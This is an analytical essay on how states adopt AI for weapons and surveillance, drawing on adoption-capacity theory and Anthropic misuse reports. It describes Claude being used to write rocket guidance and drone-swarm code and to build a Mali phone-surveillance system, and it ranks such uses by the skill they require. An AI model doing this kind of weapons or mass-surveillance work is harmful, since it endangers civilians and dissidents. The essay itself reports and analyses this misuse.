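Armed forces have often bought a new weapon and then used it badly. The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains this with adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that a military innovation spreads according to how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Few states have mastered aircraft carriers, which are very expensive and require a navy to reorganise around them. An innovation that costs little but requires a lot of change should favour young and flexible organisations, even poor ones.

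Andrea and Mauro Gilli applied similar reasoning to armed drones in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016). They expected these drones to spread slowly because building an advanced one requires a strong aerospace industry, and its owner needs trained crews, secure communications and good intelligence about where to send it.

Drones then spread quickly. Turkey has sold its Bayraktar TB2 to more than thirty countries, and Azerbaijan used it to destroy a large part of Armenia's armour in 2020. Iran supplied its allies with drones and designs. From 2022 it also supplied Russia, which later made Iran's Shahed attack drones in its own factory.

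Gilli and Gilli were mostly right about how hard it is to build a drone that can survive against a strong opponent. The Turkish TB2 was much less effective in Ukraine once Russia had organised its air defences. But Gilli and Gilli underestimated how useful a cheaper drone would be, and how many states could simply buy one. Turkey and Iran had spent decades learning to make drones, and their customers did not have to do the same. The Iranian Shahed flies to coordinates entered before launch, so using it takes little skill.

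The necessary skills can also come from outside the armed forces. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone operations. They use this example to challenge Montgomery's view that states struggle to adopt new technology. They argue that most states will already have people who know how to use AI, because it is a general commercial product. This is plausible for office work and programming, but less convincing for nuclear weapons, their main subject, because people don't learn to handle plutonium through a hobby.

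### AI in weapons

A government can buy a drone with AI already built in, in which case the manufacturer has done most of the engineering. Adding AI to weapons it already has takes far more skill, as a group in northern Yemen discovered. Anthropic found that the group was using Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group ran several copies of the model at once, one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code.

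The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, since within hours the group was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Claude could write software and run simulations, but somebody still had to build the rocket, fire it and collect measurements that would explain the failure. Gilli and Gilli described this kind of slow learning in fighter aircraft.

Anthropic's other weapons cases are similar. A small team of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones, and got as far as running simulations and loading code onto real circuit boards. A Chinese defence researcher went through 12 versions of a program that chooses which radars and missile sites to attack first. In the cases that involved weapons development, the users already had the hardware and knew how it worked. The model did the programmers' work, but the report gives no evidence that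 it replaced the engineers or the test range.

In Horowitz's terms, AI has made military software much cheaper but has done less to reduce the organizational changes an army must make to use it. Officers have to decide which sensors feed the system, when to trust it and who may order an attack on its advice. An army that punishes officers for reporting bad news could end up with a widely praised targeting system that nobody has tested properly.

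### Watching a population

Surveillance requires less of the buyer than any of these uses. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that one person, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects calls and messages, recognises people by their voices and writes a file on any phone number an officer enters. It does not require a court order, although Malian law does for some of these records.

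Mali is one of the poorest countries and has no AI industry, but it controlled its telephone companies, and technical skill could not have replaced that control. The system runs on local models inside the country, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account. Anthropic does not say how accurate the system is.

Larger security services instead use AI to get by with fewer staff. A Chinese unit that monitors religious groups has gone from many teams of analysts to a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. An Iranian unit had Claude analyse 155,216 social media posts and picked out 39 opposition accounts to watch. A Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic used the model to write to possible informants in Syria in the local dialect and to translate their replies as they came in.

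Mistakes are also less of an obstacle to repression than to hacking or building weapons. A wrong password stops an intrusion, and a faulty guidance program sends a rocket off course. If a surveillance system wrongly identifies someone as a dissident, that person may go to prison, but the system keeps working and the government may never notice or care. Fear of being watched can keep people quiet even when the surveillance is inaccurate. A government can therefore intimidate a whole population with a mediocre model and ordinary police, though it needs better results and better analysts to find a few careful opponents.

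### Which uses demand the most skill?

The table ranks the uses by how much skill the buyer must supply, from least to most, assuming the buyer already has a good open model and enough chips to run it.

| Use | People the state still needs | Why it ranks here |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and repression | Police, and one or two software engineers | The state controls the networks and files, and can tolerate errors |
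| Simple armed drones | Crews and mechanics | Suppliers sell a finished product and train its users |
| Hacking for secrets or money | A few experienced security engineers | The model does most of the work, but somebody must check it |
| Adding AI to existing weapons | Weapons engineers, testers and adaptable officers | Each failed test costs time and hardware |
| Sabotage of industrial plants | Hackers, plus engineers who know the target | The attacker has to rebuild part of the plant to practise |
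| Biological weapons | Skilled laboratory teams and good managers | Nobody sells a finished weapon, and failures are slow and hard to explain |

Chemical weapons probably belong just above biological ones, since Aum Shinrikyo managed to kill people with sarin but not with anthrax.

Surveillance and biology, at the two ends of the ranking, are the most secure placements. A single consultant's work in Mali suggests that surveillance doesn't require a large expert staff, while the Soviet, Iraqi and Japanese programmes all struggled with biology despite having trained people. Hacking is the most likely to change position. Within months, the best models went from completing half of a simulated attack to completing all of it, and a model that reliably checked its own results would remove much of the remaining need for experts.

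Uses lower in the table require more skill, which gives some protection against them, but the ranking doesn't measure how much harm a use can do. Surveillance requires the least skill, and it is also the use that a government can turn on its whole population at once.
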